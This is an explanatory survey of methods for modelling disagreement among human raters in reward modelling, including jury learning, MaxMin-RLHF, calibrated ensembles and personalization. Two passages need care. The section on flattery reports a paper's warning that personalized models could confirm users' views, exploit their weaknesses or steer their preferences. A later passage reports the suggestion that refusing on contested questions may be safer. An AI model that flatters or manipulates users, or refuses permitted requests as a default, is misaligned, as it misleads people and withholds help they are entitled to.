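Comparisons alone can't establish how large the spreads in opinion are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. On a single pair, a 60/40 vote could mean that the two answers are nearly equal in quality and people mostly agree about them, or that one is clearly better but opinions of it vary widely. Comparisons with other answers can help separate these cases. In practice, though, the model's learned means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that it had not separated them well.

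The researchers' solution is to judge each answer on its own against two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "good". If opinions of an answer follow a bell curve, the percentages of people who think it meets each standard determine the curve's mean and spread. For example, suppose the standards are set at scores of 0 and 1. If 84% of people consider an answer at least acceptable and 50% consider it good, the mean is 1 and the spread is 1. If 69% consider it acceptable and 50% consider it good, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

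With these extra judgments, or anchors, a small reward model trained on MultiPref reached 78–82% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 72% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. Accuracy did not improve on another benchmark, PPE-P. The anchors still helped when only half the data had them.

However, the experiments are weak evidence about human disagreement because the anchors came from an existing reward model or from AI judges. The proof requires the share of people who consider an answer acceptable, but these sources gave one overall rating per answer. The spread may therefore partly reflect how hard the AI's rating is to predict. Some of the accuracy gain could also come from copying a stronger model's judgments, which the Bradley–Terry model didn't have. Asking several people whether each answer is acceptable would be a better test.

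### Predicting each rater's label

The spread of labels shows how much raters differ but not which raters differ. To keep track of who gave which label, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model with a separate output for each rater. The shared part of the model learns to represent the text from all the raters' labels, and each output learns from one rater's labels to predict how that rater would judge it. The developer can combine the predicted labels by any rule or leave them separate.

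One argument for this design is that majority labels can be inconsistent even when every rater is consistent. Suppose two different groups of people each label a post, and both posts contain the same insulting phrase. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second don't, the posts will get opposite labels. A model trained on those labels can only treat the difference as noise, but a model with rater IDs can learn who objects to the phrase.

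On seven yes-or-no tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions, a model with a separate output for each rater predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. Disagreement among the outputs also predicted disagreement among the raters better than the usual measures of model uncertainty did. That makes the method useful for deciding when to send an item to a person. But a test against the majority label doesn't show how well the model predicts the labels of raters who dissent.

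The method also needs many labels from each person. The hate-speech data had 18 raters, who labeled an average of about 4,800 posts each. MultiPref has about 180 labels per rater, and PRISM has about 18 comparisons per participant. The method also produces no output for someone who joins after training.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person using the model choose whose predicted ratings count. A moderator might ask for a jury of six men and six women, split evenly among four racial and ethnic groups. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages their ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

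Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using the juries changed 14% of the decisions. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one rating for everyone.

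The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because there is no neutral standard to compare them against. A moderator could also choose a jury to get a desired result, and Gordon and colleagues make their case for systems run by well-intentioned people. But others can see the jury's composition and object to it, as they can with written guidelines.

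Later work tries to reduce the number of labels needed from each person. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes models that represent each rater as a list of numbers learned from that person's labels, so people who label similarly get similar lists. It cites a 2021 study by Kanclerz and others in which a model given a few labels per person on highly controversial texts substantially outperformed one that treated everyone alike. This suggests giving new raters the most controversial items first.

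*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and trains one output per group. It reports that this works better than training on majority labels or training a separate output for each rater, and takes less computation. Grouping can hide differences within a group, but it gives each output more data. Other researchers group people by demographics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses jury learning as one of its baselines and tests predictions for unfamiliar raters. It notes that demographic information had not improved an earlier model, much as Orlikowski and colleagues found.

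### Training for the worst-served group

Even after predicting what each group wants, developers still have to decide what a language model should write. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing the model that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, an egalitarian rule from social choice theory.

They first prove that a single reward model can't represent every group when their preferences differ. The difference between the shared reward model and a group's own is at least:

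constant × how distinctive the group is × (1 − the group's share of the data)

The proof assumes unlimited data, so the developer can't lower this minimum by collecting more labels or by adding raters in the same proportions.

The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and trained one reward model on both. With equal numbers in each group, the model predicted the first group's choices 70% of the time and the second's 67%. When the second group was twice as large, accuracy for the first fell to 49%. When it was ten times as large, accuracy for the first group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the second was 72%.

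The remedy starts by sorting raters into groups, using a procedure much like Dawid and Skene's:

1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

During the final training, the developer repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score, then adjusts the language model to raise that score. The method needs rater IDs, but the raters don't have to state their demographics.

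In one test, GPT-4 compared trained models' answers with those of the starting model. After standard training on data in which the larger group outnumbered the smaller ten to one, the model won 55% of comparisons by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. The MaxMin model won 58% and 60%. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the MaxMin model on evenly balanced groups, so a fairer comparison is the model given standard training on balanced data, which won 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Sorting the raters was also easier than it would be with real people, because everyone in a simulated group followed the same instructions.

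MaxMin training works best when the groups' preferences are compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the labels favored positive film reviews and 20% favored short ones. Standard training produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin training produced short, positive ones that suited both groups. If one group wants short answers and the other wants long ones, no answer suits both. The model would then write each kind half the time, even if only 1% of people want long answers. Average satisfaction would be 50%, compared with 99% if the model always wrote short answers.

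The rule also depends on comparing scores between groups. Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter within a group, so adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it can change which group looks worst off. A developer has to put the scores on a common scale first, and choosing that scale is partly a decision about whose dissatisfaction counts for more.

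### Several reward models that split as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) describes an ensemble, a small set of reward models with different weights, trained to split on each pair of answers in the same proportions as people. If 60% of people prefer the short necklace answer, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. The method needs several labels on each pair, but it doesn't need to identify raters or groups.

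Exactly matching the population's votes is computationally hard, but a close match doesn't require many models. If a developer picked 25 people at random and built a perfect reward model for each, the models' vote split on any pair would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the population's, whether the population was a thousand people or a billion. The researchers prove a general version of this result. They also prove that a developer can remove members with extreme views without losing much accuracy.

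One method builds an ensemble of reward models by training the first on the vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, adjusting the weights after each addition. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that always sides with the majority. The gains tapered off at around six models.

A single reward model is an easy baseline for an ensemble to beat, though, if it counts as a 100% vote for the majority. On a 60/40 pair, its squared error is 0.16. Two reward models that always disagree would predict 50%, for an error of 0.01, without learning anything about people. They would beat the single model on any pair less lopsided than 75/25, and the average majority in MultiPref was only 63%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict 60%. The ensemble's real advantage is that each member has a consistent ranking,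 which a developer can use to train a separate language model.

A weighted set of language models could prevent the shift from 60/40 to 98/2 in the final stage of training. Each model can strongly favor its own kind of answer, while the system picks among them in proportion to their weights, so about 40% of users would see the long answer. The system could instead show several answers side by side, combine them into one, or use the model that best fits a user's stated preference. All these options require running several models.

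Without rater IDs, the members of an ensemble may not correspond to real people. If 40% of raters prefer long answers and 40% prefer formal ones, the vote shares don't show whether they are the same people. An ensemble could match every vote share and still include a member whose combination of tastes is rare among raters. Matching votes on pairs also doesn't guarantee that the right share of members will rank an answer first among three or more. To ensure that, raters would have to rank longer lists.

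### Scoring answers for one person

A personalized reward model scores the same answer differently for different users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model infers a user's preferences from some of that person's comparisons and uses those preferences to predict the rest. A user who prefers formal answers and one who prefers casual ones can then each have a clear ranking.

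Researchers disagree about how many labels it takes to adapt a model to each person. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a reward model on personalized data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The model predicted 60% of choices from one earlier comparison per user, 65% from two, and 73% from three or four. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tries to find a starting model that adapts quickly to new people. Its experiments on summaries of Reddit posts used 100 or 150 comparisons from each known user and 50 from each new one.

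The figure of three is encouraging, but it comes from one benchmark. On PRISM, *P-GenRM* reached only 65–68%. The shared reward model in *PEBS* predicted 64% of choices by new PRISM participants, so personalization may add little there. However, the two papers used different models and tests. Noise also limits these figures. If people depart from their own preferences 20% of the time, even a perfect model of each person would predict only 80% of their choices.

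*PerSPL* (2026) supplements a user's few comparisons with a large pool of answers that nobody has compared. The model learns from the user's comparisons, predicts how that user would judge the other answers, and trains on its own predictions. This can extend a well-supported preference to new subjects, but it could also reinforce an early mistake about what the user prefers.

### When noise looks like a minority

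All these methods can preserve mistakes along with opinions. Suppose everyone prefers short answers but picks the long one by mistake 20% of the time. The labels will split about 80/20, and a pairwise calibrated ensemble should give 20% of its weight to reward models that favor long answers, even though nobody prefers them.

Rater IDs help separate preferences from mistakes, because models of individual raters can distinguish someone who regularly picks long answers from someone who occasionally slips. An ensemble trained only on vote shares can't make that distinction. Repeating items helps identify preferences that appear in only a few pairs.

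Personalized models face the same problem with less data. If three comparisons all test the same preference and a user errs 20% of the time, there is a 49% chance that at least one is misleading. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* responds that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a model can ask the user when a preference is unclear. This approach is reasonable for style, where a wrong guess is easy to correct.

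### When a group has few labels

Methods that share information between raters make better use of scarce labels. But when a model has little data on a rater, its prediction relies mostly on what it learned from others, most of whom belong to the majority. An unusual rater with five labels may therefore look more typical than a similar rater with 500. Jury learning can't fully solve this by giving a small group more seats, because the jurors still come from the group's few members in the dataset. If the group has three raters, filling half the jury with them repeats the same three people's predicted opinions.

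Recruiting more people from small groups is the better remedy, as it is for a lopsided pool. For groups nobody named in advance, sorting raters by their choices can help, but only if the pool already includes enough members of the group.

### When personalization flatters or isolates

A model that learns what a user likes may learn to agree with the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for personalization but warns that a personalized model could confirm a user's existing views, make the user too comfortable with those views to reconsider them, or use what it knows about someone's weaknesses to persuade them. It could also gradually change what people want to suit the company that runs it.

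The paper proposes "bounded personalization", in which models would freely adapt tone, length, format and technical level. They could adapt on value-laden subjects only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the model has inferred about them. Factual accuracy and protections against harming others would be the same for everyone. The paper adds that many people don't want to hear only views like their own, and that a model could learn that preference too.

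It also argues that a single model for everyone carries the opposite risk, citing a 2026 study in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* offers a compromise by using a handful of shared reward models, which can't be tailored closely enough to flatter each person.

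These limits seem right for length and format, where a minority can get what it wants without making anyone else worse off. They are harder to apply where style affects substance. For example, the paper treats a preference for confident answers as legitimate, but a confident answer to a medical question could mislead the user when the evidence is uncertain. The paper offers arguments and a framework, but no test of whether the safeguards work.

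### When everyone gets the same answer

Developers who keep minority judgments still have to choose between conflicting judgments when an output can't vary by user. A company needs one rule about which requests its chatbot will refuse, and a public website may show everyone the same summary. A model also needs a default for users whose preferences are unknown.

With a jury, the developer specifies whose judgments decide the answer, while MaxMin training gives priority to the group the model serves worst. A distributional reward model can flag a contested question so that the system asks the user what they meant or presents several views. Unlike a majority vote, these methods also show the developer who will be dissatisfied with a single answer.

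A single language model can also learn to give different answers in roughly the proportions people do. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model on American opinion surveys. On new questions, its average distance from the real split of answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Training another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud* had unexpected side effects, including a loss of creative ability. Even when the proportions are right, each user sees only one answer, and choosing that answer at random makes little sense for medical advice. On highly contested subjects, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than mirroring public opinion.

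AI judges that compare models may penalize those that give such cautious answers. Zhang and colleagues used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred complying every time. On six unclear prompts where a model asked for clarification, it lost five times. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability.

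### What a dataset has to record

Which of these methods a developer can use depends on what it recorded when the raters did their work.

| Method | Several raters on the same item | Rater or user IDs | Other useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward models | Helpful | Not needed | Ties and strength of preference |
| Anchored distributional models | Helpful | Not needed | Judgments of each answer on its own |
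| Models of individual raters | Not essential | Needed | Many labels per rater |
| Jury learning | Not essential | Needed | Raters' relevant characteristics |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Not essential | Needed | Enough labels per rater to find groups |
| Pairwise calibrated ensembles | Needed | Not needed | Rankings of longer lists |
| Personalized reward models | Not essential | Needed | Each user's earlier choices |

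Rater IDs make the largest difference for the least money. An ID can be a random code, but it has to stay the same across sessions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personalized reward models generally rely on lasting user IDs or records of past interactions. Both create a privacy risk, because a person's choices can reveal political views or health problems even without a name. A developer can keep the full record internally and publish broader age bands or regions, so that a rare combination of characteristics doesn't identify anyone.

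Some items should go to several raters, and some should go back to the same rater later. The dataset should mark a rater's second judgment of an item as a repeat and record the date and the order in which the answers appeared. Otherwise, someone may count a repeat as a new person's vote, or mistake a habit of picking the first answer for a change of mind.

The rating form should distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones, and it should ask for reasons on a sample of items. Sorting raters by their choices or training an ensemble of reward models doesn't produce a description of what each group or model prefers. Written reasons can help supply one. If the people in one group repeatedly write that they want sources, the developer can describe that group as "prefers answers with sources" and offer the option to users who were never raters.
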